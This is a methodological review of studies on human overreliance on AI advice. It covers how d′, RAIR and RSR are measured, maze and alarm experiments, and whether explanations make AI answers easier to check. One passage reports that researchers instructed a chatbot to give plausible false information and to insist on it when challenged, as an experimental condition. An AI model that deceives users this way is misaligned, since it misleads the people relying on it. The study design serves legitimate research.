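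Studies also define a hit differently. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and gave some of them an AI's recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the designs, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. A hit in this experiment is a correctly detected theme, so d′ measures how well people detect themes and doesn't directly measure how well they tell good advice from bad.

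A rise in d′ is better evidence of checking than a fall in overreliance, but it doesn't prove that lower effort was the cause, because people who feel more responsible may also check more. Under the cost-benefit model, if checks are reliable, people who check more will catch more errors but have little reason to reject right advice, so underreliance should hardly change. With treatment B, underreliance rises from 5 to 15 percent, which suggests that some of the fall in overreliance came from scepticism. Experimenters should therefore report d′ together with how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

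Estimating d′ also takes a lot of data. If the figures for baseline and treatment B each came from 100 independent answers, the difference of 0.44 would have a standard error of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain it. For individuals, the formula also gives an infinite value when someone follows all of one kind of advice or none of it, which happens often when each person sees only three wrong answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), where the task was to spot AI teammates, uses a common correction that adds half a response to the count and one to the number of trials. With this correction, someone who follows all nine right answers and none of the three wrong ones gets a d′ of 2.80, and following one wrong answer would lower it to 1.96.

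It is usually better to fit one statistical model to everyone's answers and test whether the treatment affects right and wrong advice differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates why that comparison needs its own test. Explanations significantly raised the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent). But the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

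### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, so at least five reported overreliance without underreliance. Eight of the 22 reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. Another common measure is the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Neither measure distinguishes correct AI answers from incorrect ones.

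Ten of the studies used relative AI reliance (RAIR), a measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and nine used its companion, relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is how often a person switches to the right answer when their own first answer is wrong and the AI is right. RSR is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, such agreement does not clearly show reliance.

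Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 of 100 two-answer questions right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64 questions, only the AI on 16, only the person on 16, and neither on 4. If the person switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the 16 questions where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer on 10 of the 16 where only they are right, RAIR is 75 percent and RSR is 62.5 percent. The strict definition of overreliance counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one, so the rate is 6 out of 16, or 37.5 percent. The broader definition also counts the 4 questions that both got wrong, which raises the rate for the same behaviour to 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.

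Berger and colleagues applied the same split to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34 percent of cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and were reluctant to switch. Having to answer first may have added to this reluctance.

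RAIR and RSR require a first answer, which 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected. The two measures can't compare people who answer first with people who see the advice immediately, because the second group has no first answers. They also leave out some of the data. If a participant gets wrong advice on three questions and would get 80 percent of questions right alone, only about 2.4 of those cases count towards RSR, and some participants will have none. Cabitza and colleagues' alternative classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, including odd cases in which a person is right, gets correct advice and still ends up wrong.

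### Records of what people do

Because final answers don't show whether people checked first, experimenters also need to record what people do before they decide.

If the evidence is behind a button, experimenters can record who opens it and estimate how often people check, which is c in the earlier formula for overreliance (unrelated to the response bias c). However, the extra click makes checking slightly more work, and people may open a document without reading it. Others may leave it closed because they already know the answer. Asking people afterwards what the evidence said, as one could with Skitka's gauges, would help show who had taken it in.

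*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured people's use of the AI's explanations separately from their use of the underlying evidence, and found a difference that a single measure of engagement would have hidden. People who used the explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on it less.

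Time on a trial is easy to record but hard to interpret. A long pause may mean careful checking, confusion or distraction, and a quick response may come from an expert. The experimenter may also impose some of the time, as with the 30-second wait in one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs. Comparing the same person's times on right and wrong advice is more informative, because people who take longer over wrong advice have probably noticed a problem.

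Web searches are stronger evidence that someone looked beyond the AI. But the person may be solving the problem from scratch rather than checking the AI's answer, and a browser log will miss a search on another device. None of these records measures mental effort directly, because someone can think hard without touching the mouse.

Such records are more attractive for studying chatbot use, because a long conversation has no single moment at which the person accepts or rejects an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged 77 people as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to stand by it if challenged. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling,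 typing, copying and pasting, and software grouped similar sequences of these actions lasting 10 to 60 seconds.

They found five patterns. When planning the trip, people with high overreliance made five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often of whole paragraphs, while those with low overreliance made one to three and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People with low overreliance also tended to read the task closely at the start. In the ranking task, those with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while others consulted it and then finished alone. When summarising, people with high overreliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance made small, precise edits. The fifth pattern covered only nine people, who paused and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but still accepted its false answer.

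Liu and colleagues interpret most of these differences as effects of effort, but their records show only correlations, so other causes are possible. They acknowledge that the 15-minute limit on each task may have encouraged shortcuts and that people differed in motivation and expertise. The link between copying and overreliance is partly automatic, since anyone who pastes a paragraph unchanged also pastes its errors. The software gave every sequence the person's overreliance score for the whole task, so a burst of copying may have been unrelated to the errors that produced the score.

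Their measures of overreliance also differ from the usual one. For the article and the trip, they counted how much of the planted false information remained in the final text, but not how much true information people had rejected. In the ranking task, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot, so a low score could result from using good advice poorly as well as from accepting bad advice.

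The nine people who questioned the chatbot show why time and activity can be misleading measures of checking. They did extra work, but they asked the same source that had misled them, and one reported being convinced by it. An experimenter who counted every follow-up question as a check would have included theirs, even though those questions gave them no independent evidence.

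## Making an AI's answer cheaper to check

If the effort account is right, people should follow fewer wrong answers when errors take less work to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, and most of their results fit the prediction. Other researchers had earlier let operators of alarm systems look up the raw data behind an alarm. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference to how often the operators checked.

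### The maze task

Each maze had a start and four exits, and only one exit connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Easy mazes measured 10 × 10 cells, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50.

Participants who saw only the AI's suggested exit had to solve the maze to check it. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted a path from the start to that exit. The path was the true route when the AI was right and went through a wall when it was wrong, so participants could check the suggestion by following the path and looking for a crossing. This should take far less work than searching for a route in a hard maze, but it saves very little in an easy one.

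Finding a crossing shows that the suggested exit is wrong but not which exit is right, so a participant who then guessed among the other three would be right only a third of the time. Participants in the first three studies received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes' work. Wrong answers didn't reduce their pay, so they had no financial reason to check, and working quickly saved them time.

### Study 1: mazes with and without a highlighted path

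The participants in Study 1 were 340 crowd workers. Half saw only the AI's suggestion, and half also saw the highlighted path. Within each half, 85 people did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of which had wrong suggestions, and 85 did 15 hard mazes, three of which had wrong suggestions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered their predictions. They expected people without an explanation to overrely more in medium mazes than in easy ones. They expected a highlighted path to reduce overreliance in medium and hard mazes but make no difference in easy ones. The results met their criteria for all four predictions except the one about highlighted paths in medium mazes. A fifth prediction, about need for cognition, also failed.

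The estimates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state their units. The appendix gives the statistical models' formulas but no scale, and the overreliance rates themselves appear almost entirely in graphs. The estimates can't be percentage points, since one interval extends to 154. They are probably differences in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of following a wrong answer are the share of wrong answers followed divided by the share rejected, and a difference of 1.74 in log-odds means the odds differ by a factor of 5.7.

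The table lists the main comparisons from Studies 1 to 3 on this reading. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first. Under the model, each 95 percent credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference.

| Mazes | Comparison | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and easy | No explanation: medium vs easy | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
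| Easy | No explanation vs highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Medium | No explanation vs highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Hard | No explanation vs highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Medium | Written vs highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Hard | Written vs highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Hard | No explanation vs path that stops at the wall | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 28 |
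| Hard | Highlighted path vs path that stops at the wall | 1.48 (−0.49 to 3.60) | 4.4 |
| Hard | Highlighted path vs path that turns blue at the wall | 39.8 (3.8 to 152) | Not meaningful |

The effect is large in hard mazes. A participant who would follow half of the wrong answers without an explanation would follow about 15 percent of them with a highlighted path (interval 6 to 29 percent). In an unplanned analysis, overall accuracy in hard mazes also rose, which suggests that participants were not simply rejecting more suggestions, whether right or wrong.

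The easy mazes could hardly have shown an effect, whatever explains overreliance, because there was so little overreliance to reduce. The estimate in the table implies that a participant who follows half of the wrong answers in medium mazes would follow about 2 percent of the wrong answers in easy ones.

The failed prediction for medium mazes is more informative, though its meaning is unclear. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough for the path to save much work. Their framework allows for this explanation, but they offered it only after seeing the result. The interval for medium mazes also includes effects larger than the estimate for hard mazes, so the path may well have helped.

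Study 1 doesn't establish the framework's prediction that explanations help more in hard mazes than in easier ones. A clear effect in one condition and an unclear effect in another don't show that the two effects differ. The estimate for hard mazes is 0.82 higher than the one for medium mazes, but a rough interval for that difference, calculated from the published intervals, runs from about −0.7 to 2.3.

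Harder mazes take more work, but they also make people less confident in their own answers, which could also explain why people overrelied more on the AI as mazes got harder. Suppose someone solves 65 percent of hard mazes correctly, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's and spread evenly over the wrong exits. When they disagree with the AI, it is right about 61 percent of the time, so they should defer to it even if they enjoy solving mazes. If they solve 95 percent of easy mazes, the AI is right in only about 17 percent of disagreements, so they should keep their own answer.

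This explanation applies mainly to people who lost their way in the maze, made a mistake or gave up, because someone who has traced a complete route knows that it is correct. But a person who searched for five minutes, failed and then accepted the AI's exit did not overrely to avoid work. The questionnaire asked how difficult the task was with and without the AI and how accurate the AI seemed, but not how confident people were in their own answers. It also asked whether they usually solved the maze first, checked the AI's suggestion or always accepted it. Comparing overreliance among these groups would help show whether people had tried the maze before deferring.

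Vasconcelos and colleagues' fifth prediction was that highlighted paths would matter less to people with a high need for cognition, who might check the AI's answer even when that is hard work. They found no clear sign of this in hard mazes (0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49), but an unplanned analysis found the expected pattern in medium mazes. They suggest that hard mazes may have been too difficult even for people who enjoy thinking. If so, ability would again be part of the explanation, along with effort.

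### Study 2: the same path in words

Study 2 kept the mazes the same and changed only the explanation, which makes it a cleaner test than varying the difficulty. A new group of 170 participants saw the AI's path as a list of directions, one word per step (such as "left, up, right"), and had to trace it through the maze to check an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with the 170 people from Study 1 who had seen highlighted paths.

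In both medium and hard mazes, the odds of following a wrong answer were about five times higher with written paths. This is the best evidence in the series that the effort of checking matters, since both groups had the same information about the AI's route. In an unplanned comparison, the researchers found no difference between written paths and no explanation. They took this to suggest that an explanation people can't easily use doesn't make them trust the AI more.

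The medium mazes leave some doubt about that. Participants could ignore the written path and solve the maze themselves, so it shouldn't have made checking harder than having no explanation. If only the work of checking mattered, highlighted paths should have had about the same advantage over written paths as over no explanation. They did in hard mazes (1.63 and 1.74, respectively), but in medium mazes the advantage was 1.63 over written paths and only 0.92 over no explanation. The gap could easily be chance, or it could mean that written paths made the AI somewhat more persuasive.

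It is also easier to make a mistake when checking a written path. Someone who loses their place in a long list of directions may miss the point where the path crosses a wall, even if they try hard. The experiment had no group that was required to check every path, so it can't show how much of the difference came from people skipping the check and how much came from people checking but missing the error.

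Because the participants with written paths joined later, assignment to explanations was not random. The two groups came from the same crowdsourcing platform under the same entry rules, but they could still have differed. Studies 1 and 2 also share data, so they don't confirm each other independently. If the people with highlighted paths happened to be unusually careful, the path would have looked more effective in both studies. Study 4, which was mainly about bonuses, reduces this worry because it compared highlighted paths with no explanation in 114 new people and found an even larger difference in hard mazes (2.47, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36).

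### Study 3: errors in plain sight

In Study 3, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked whether any overreliance would remain if the AI's mistakes were very obvious. They recruited 31 more people for the hard mazes. The highlighted path stopped where it reached a wall for 16 of them and continued past the wall in blue for the other 15. The researchers compared these groups with the 255 people who had done hard mazes in Studies 1 and 2. They did not preregister Study 3.

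Nobody in the blue-path group followed a wrong answer, so overreliance was 0 percent. The researchers concluded that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong.

The group had only 15 people, each given three wrong answers, so it could easily have included no one from a minority who behave differently. If 18 percent of people would follow at least one such answer, about one in 20 groups of this size would include none of them. The estimated difference of 39.8 from ordinary highlighting can't measure the size of the effect, because log-odds have no lower limit as a share approaches zero, so the model can fit almost any large number.

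The blue path also could make the search unnecessary, as well as easier. It appeared only when the AI was wrong, and participants had practised with feedback on their answers, so they could learn that blue meant wrong and stop looking at walls. In terms of the earlier model, the path gave them the result of the check and also indicated that the AI's chance of being right on that trial was close to zero. Even someone who normally overestimates the AI would then reject its answer. Few real systems could offer such an explanation, since software that can mark the illegal part of a route in blue could use the same information to correct the answer.

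The result is more useful as evidence about the second form of authority, in which people follow an AI against conclusive evidence. None of these 15 people did so, at least with an anonymous maze solver. The path that stopped at the wall is closer to a test of whether easier checking helps, because participants still had to notice that it never reached the exit. People who saw this path overrelied less than people given no explanation, but the comparison with an ordinary highlighted path was inconclusive.

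### Study 5: the price of an explanation

In Study 5, the effort discounting experiment, participants chose between 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and fewer credits for doing it with an explanation too. For half of the 76 participants, the explanations were highlighted paths, in both easy and medium mazes. The other half had highlighted and written paths in medium mazes. After some practice, they made five choices and did each maze in the form they had chosen. The lower offer started at 50 credits.

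Suppose a participant would give up 30 credits for an explanation, so that 70 credits with one seem worth the same as 100 without. She refuses the first offer of 50 credits with an explanation because it is too low. The computer raises the offer to 75, which she accepts, then lowers it to 62.5, which she refuses. If the search keeps halving the remaining range, the next offers would be 68.75, which she refuses, and 71.9, which she accepts. The final value would be 70.3, which implies that she values the explanation at 29.7 credits, very close to the true 30.

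Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their procedure as equivalent to such a search, but the formula they give works differently. If a participant chooses the suggestion alone, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and 100. If she chooses the explanation, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and the previous one, with zero used as the previous offer in the first round.

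| Choice | Halving search: offer | Her choice | Published formula: offer | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Suggestion alone | 50 | Suggestion alone |
| 2 | 75 | Explanation | 75 | Explanation |
| 3 | 62.5 | Suggestion alone | 62.5 | Suggestion alone |
| 4 | 68.75 | Suggestion alone | 81.25 | Explanation |
| 5 | 71.9 | Explanation | 71.9 | Explanation |
| Final value | 70.3 | | 76.6 | |

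The published formula gives her a price of 23.4 credits instead of 29.7. Someone who always took the explanation would get a price of 67, compared with 98 under a halving search. The error may be only in the printed formula. If the software also used it, the procedure probably understated high prices, which would make real differences look smaller.

On average, participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones (interval 5 to 29). A credit was worth half as much in easy mazes, so the difference in money was even larger. The amounts they gave up for highlighted and written paths differed by about 19 credits (interval 10 to 28).

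Both differences are in the direction the framework predicts, and the researchers concluded that people make a strategic decision to overrely. But the size of the prices doesn't fit that conclusion well. A participant who wants credits for little work can choose the suggestion alone and accept it unchecked. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, this earns an expected 80 credits for almost no effort. So even an effortless explanation that guaranteed the right answer would be worth at most 20 credits.

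The lowest price the procedure can record is 1.6 credits, so if highlighted paths were worth about 19 credits more than written ones, their average price must have been at least 20. The interval is wide, so the true figure could be lower. Participants seem to have paid as much for a check that still took some effort as a perfect, effortless one could be worth. They may have thought the AI was less accurate than it was, or cared about solving the maze for its own sake. Some may never have considered accepting an answer unchecked, which would be odd if overreliance is a strategic choice.

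### Low trust and an abandoned task

To keep trust from affecting their results, Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback, gave the AI no name, called its answers "suggestions" and didn't tell participants how accurate it was. In pilot studies, small changes of this kind had affected the results, as had adding a progress bar or showing the number of questions, so the researchers chose the most neutral version of each.

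These precautions make it easier to attribute differences between the groups to the explanations, but they also limit any effect of the AI's perceived authority. People may treat a named assistant that has answered hundreds of their questions correctly differently from an anonymous maze solver. The maze experiments therefore can't show how much overreliance authority causes elsewhere. An experimenter could test this by running the same mazes with two descriptions of the AI, one neutral and one presenting it as an expert system, and checking whether highlighted paths help as much in both.

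Before the maze experiments, the researchers had preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the relevant words. The effects did not seem large, so the researchers stopped with far fewer participants than planned and did not report the results. They suggest that five paragraphs took little more effort than one because people could skim for keywords. Among people given the hard version without an explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching.

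That explanation is plausible, but it too was made after the fact. The published evidence also comes from a task the researchers chose after another had failed to show the effect. Looking for an answer in a few paragraphs is much closer than solving a maze to what people do with a chatbot, so the unreported results matter to anyone who wants to apply the maze findings.

Later researchers have treated the findings as settled. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), for example, cites them as showing that easily digestible explanations reduce overreliance. Independent replications are hard to find, but Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025), in *WebXAII*, have made it easier to run one by building free software for experiments on AI explanations. They recreated the maze study to show that the software could present the whole procedure, not to retest the result.

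### Alarms and raw data

Alarm systems raise a similar problem, because an alarm may be false and an operator can act on it, ignore it or spend time checking it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals while containers of finished product passed through a control station. A red light meant the system had classified a container as faulty, and the students could send it for rework or let it pass. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were correct, and the students knew their group's figure.

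In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alarm. In the second, another 80 could open the raw data, which always showed whether the alarm was correct. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do any sums. In the third, 60 more students had to inspect two readings instead of one to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds. If people skip checks to save effort, the students in the third experiment should have checked less often than those in the second.

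Manzey and colleagues found that participants checked alarms slightly less often when checking took longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, checking was the most common response to an alarm in every group except the one where 90 percent of alarms were correct. In that group, 5 of 16 students obeyed nearly every alarm without checking when a check took eight seconds, and 6 of 12 did when it took 14. The effort account predicts a difference in this direction, but the groups are far too small to establish one.

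The students even checked more than the points justified. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container, lost two for a wrong one and earned 1.5 for each correct order. Students in the first experiment who had mostly false alarms completed an order about every ten seconds, so they missed out on roughly 1.2 points from orders during an eight-second check and about 2 during a 14-second check. When only 10 percent of alarms were correct, ignoring them all earned an average of 1.6 points per alarm and checking earned 2. Each check therefore gained students in that group an average of 0.4 points, less than the 1.2 or 2 points they could have earned from orders in the same time.

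Manzey and colleagues noticed that students accepted a 10 percent risk of reworking a good container more readily than a 10 percent risk of letting a faulty one through, even though both mistakes lost them the same number of points. The students seem to have cared about missing a real fault for reasons other than pay. If so, they may still have thought 14 seconds worth spending, and the result is consistent with the cost-benefit framework, although an experimenter who had predicted their behaviour from the points and the seconds would have been wrong.

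Making a check possible had a much greater effect than changing how long it took. In the first experiment, 16 of the 35 students in the groups where at most half of the alarms were correct ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms. In the second, no student in the groups with the fewest correct alarms did so. A fourth experiment added another task to do at the same time, which did change how students responded. Competing demands on attention may therefore matter more than the length of the check, as in Skitka's flight simulation, where looking at a gauge meant neglecting a moving target.

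In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey varied how much effort checking took and compared simple on-off alarms with graded alarms, which indicate how likely a fault is. Graded alarms should become more useful as checking takes more effort, because they show operators which warnings are worth checking. However, the researchers found that graded alarms had no advantage over on-off alarms when checking took more effort.

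In a related experiment, *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey varied how reliable an alarm was. People's estimates of its reliability (p in the earlier model) predicted how often they responded, but the researchers could not show that trust was the link between the two.

Another human-factors experiment varied both the cost of errors and the cost of checking a decision aid. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74 did a counting task with an imperfect aid, and could accept its count or do the counting themselves. They relied on the aid less when errors cost more, as a cost-benefit framework predicts. But they relied on it more when checking cost less, which is the opposite of what the framework predicts and is hard to reconcile with the effort account. This doesn't show that lower checking costs increased overreliance,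 because reliance here included accepting right counts as well as wrong ones, and participants generally relied on the aid too little. The younger adults adjusted more to the changing costs than the older ones did, so an experiment that recruits only students may overestimate how much people in general respond to such changes.

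## Why many AI explanations do not make checking cheaper

A highlighted path helps a person check an AI's solution to a maze because it shows them where to look for a wall blocking the way. Most explanations in experiments on AI advice instead show things like which words in a review most influenced the AI's verdict. A person can study those words and still not know whether the verdict is right.

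Fok and Weld argue that this difference explains a confusing set of results. Many researchers hope for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer. People could check the exit from the maze just as easily if different software had drawn the route afterwards.

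They classified 29 tasks from published experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This did not happen in 21 of the other 24 tasks. It happened in the remaining three, but it also happened there when people saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld made these judgements after the experiments' results were public, and in several of the 21 failures the AI was so much more accurate than people that people could add little. One of the five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which Fok and Weld co-wrote, had listed it among studies where the AI would have done better alone.

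### From no verification to full verification

Explanations work best for problems that take a long time to solve but little time to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding a colouring may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once. Similarly, a route drawn through a maze is easier to check than to find.

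At the other extreme, nothing on the screen helps a person judge whether the answer is right, or the AI's errors are random, so a person can't spot a pattern in them. Most tasks lie in between. The table arranges Fok and Weld's examples roughly from least to most verifiable.

| Task | Explanation | What a person can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | The factors that most influenced the AI | Very little, since the outcome depends partly on future events |
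| Judge whether a film review is positive | The most influential phrases, highlighted | What those phrases mean, but not the verdict of the whole review |
| Find a route through a maze | The first 90 percent of a route | Most of the route, with a short search left to do |
| Say where Einstein was born | A highlighted sentence from a trusted source | The answer, if the source is right |
| Find a route through a maze | A complete route | The answer |

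A highlighted sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles the question about him. In the film review, the same kind of highlighting picks out praise for the special effects, which doesn't settle what the reviewer thought of the film. The reviewer in the example goes on to call it terrible.

Checking an AI's answer also depends on what the person knows. To check a route through a maze, a person has to know that it can't cross walls, and a highlighted spot on a lung scan is useful only to someone who can tell whether it lies inside the lung.

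### One-sided checks

Even in a maze, a drawn route can only prove that the exit is reachable. Suppose an AI is asked whether any route leads to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. If the route crosses no walls, the answer is right. If it crosses one, the AI's reasoning is wrong, but another route may exist, so the person still has to search the maze. The person also has to search if the AI answers no, because it then has no route to draw.

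The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem because the AI's path crossed a wall only when the suggested exit was wrong. A real system might suggest the right exit but draw a faulty path to it. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and draws a faulty path for every wrong answer and a tenth of the right ones, 28 of every 100 answers come with a faulty path, and 8 of those are right. A person who rejects all 28 never overrelies but rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, an underreliance rate of 10 percent.

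Fok and Weld call this case "right for the wrong reason". They contrast it with plausible but wrong answers, where the AI errs for a credible reason and the explanation does not reveal the error. Explanations that only list influential words or factors have both problems.

Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route from the start. Drawing a legal route to the AI's chosen exit would not help, because it shows only that the exit is reachable. The person would still have to find routes to the other two exits to compare them. Fok and Weld expect complementary performance if the AI instead draws the shortest route to each exit.

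They offer both predictions as conjectures and have not tested them. The second also depends on whether the maze has loops. If it has none, only one direct route leads to each exit, so any legal route without detours is the shortest. If it has loops, the AI could draw a needlessly long route to one exit, and the person would notice only by searching for a shorter one.

### Reviews and law-school questions

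Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but in the experiments Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was also much more accurate than the people. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored about 75 percent even with help, while the AI scored 87 percent. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their scores, even if they learn nothing from the explanation.

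Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people in pilot studies.

| Task | Questions | AI alone | People alone (pilot) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% | Highlighted phrases |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% | Highlighted phrases |
| Law School Admission Test (LSAT), four options | 20 | 65% | 67% | An argument of one or two sentences |

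The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 people completed each version of each task after screening. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation. For some, it supported only the AI's answer, and for others, it supported the AI's top two answers. A third kind, called adaptive explanation, included the case for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

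For the reviews, software called LIME estimated which words had most influenced the AI and highlighted them. In another version, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand. For the LSAT, a researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong ones.

Participants learned after every question whether they had been right. They earned 5 cents for each review they got right, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90 percent or a dollar for scoring above 95 percent. Accepting every AI answer could not earn that bonus, but on the LSAT questions it would give a score of 65 percent, enough for the second of three bonuses.

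People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score beat both the AI and people working alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they scored 89 percent, the AI 84 percent, and people working alone 82 percent. Adding explanations did not measurably improve scores. People who also saw phrases supporting the AI's answer scored 88 percent. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from −2.5 to +0.6 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Results for the other tasks were similar, and phrases picked by hand did no better than phrases picked by software.

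The overall scores do not show how explanations changed people's responses to right and wrong advice. Explanations that supported only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the same explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and the LSAT, but improved performance by 5 percent on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. They plotted accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, but reported significance tests only for overall accuracy.

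Small changes can produce this pattern when the AI gives 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more of each, their score stays the same but their overreliance rises by 12.5 percentage points.

Adaptive explanations made people less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People may already have been able to decide when to check the AI largely from its confidence score. In each review task, seven of the 25 less confident answers were wrong, compared with only one of the 25 more confident ones. A person who is right 90 percent of the time after reading a review carefully would gain 18 percentage points in accuracy by relying on their own judgement for the less confident answers, but lose 6 by doing so for the others. Some participants seem to have used the score this way. One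 wrote of the AI, which was named Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it."

### What the effort account explains

The cost-benefit framework explains well why highlighted phrases didn't reduce overreliance. With or without highlighting, people have to read a review to find out whether it is positive overall. They still have to read it when a researcher chooses the phrases, which would explain why those highlights worked no better than the software's. Anyone using this framework could have predicted both results.

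The framework doesn't explain as easily why overreliance would rise. If an explanation doesn't change the effort of checking or anything else, people should follow as many wrong answers as before. One possible reason for a rise is that highlighting makes a poor check easier. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27 percent of those with beer reviews and 32 percent of those with book reviews said they used them to read faster. Someone who stops at a highlighted opening sentence saves effort but misses the reviewer's disappointment at the end, so both C and q fall in the earlier model.

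That account may be right, but it relies on what participants said afterwards. It also doesn't explain the LSAT result, because the LSAT explanations gave people more to read. Bansal and colleagues reported that about 17 percent of people in the review tasks used explanations to check the AI, but only 2 percent did so on the LSAT. They suggested, also after the fact, that the LSAT explanations took more work to verify.

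Book reviews are another difficult case. Most people working alone got the right answer on the reviews that the AI misjudged, so these mistakes took little effort to find. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less. This explanation depends on p, the AI's perceived accuracy, rather than on effort. Thirty percent of participants said they had mostly ignored the AI on book reviews, compared with 23 percent on beer reviews and 11 percent on the LSAT.

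The researchers didn't measure how much work it took to verify an answer with each explanation, so blaming the null results on laborious checks is circular.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may instead treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and accept more of its answers, whatever the explanation contains. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, including one in which its quality made no difference. In the earlier model, this raises p, so people should check less and accept more answers, both right and wrong, with little change in discrimination.

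This fits the beer reviews and the LSAT better than the simplest effort account does. But the LSAT explanations also contained real arguments, some of them for wrong answers. A person convinced by a good argument for the wrong option is responding to its content rather than to the mere fact that the AI gave an explanation.

A placebo explanation would help to separate these possibilities. In a maze experiment, it could be a sentence stating how many routes the AI compared before choosing an exit, which sounds competent but gives people nothing to check. People who see the placebo should overrely as much as people with no explanation if only the effort of checking matters, and more if an explanation works as a sign of competence.

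An explanation may make an answer easier to check while also making the AI seem more competent. Suppose overreliance is 50 percent without an explanation, 60 percent with a placebo explanation and 45 percent with a highlighted path. Compared with no explanation, the path reduces overreliance by 5 percentage points. But if the path looks as impressive as the placebo, its apparent competence raises overreliance by 10 points, and making the answer checkable lowers it by 15.

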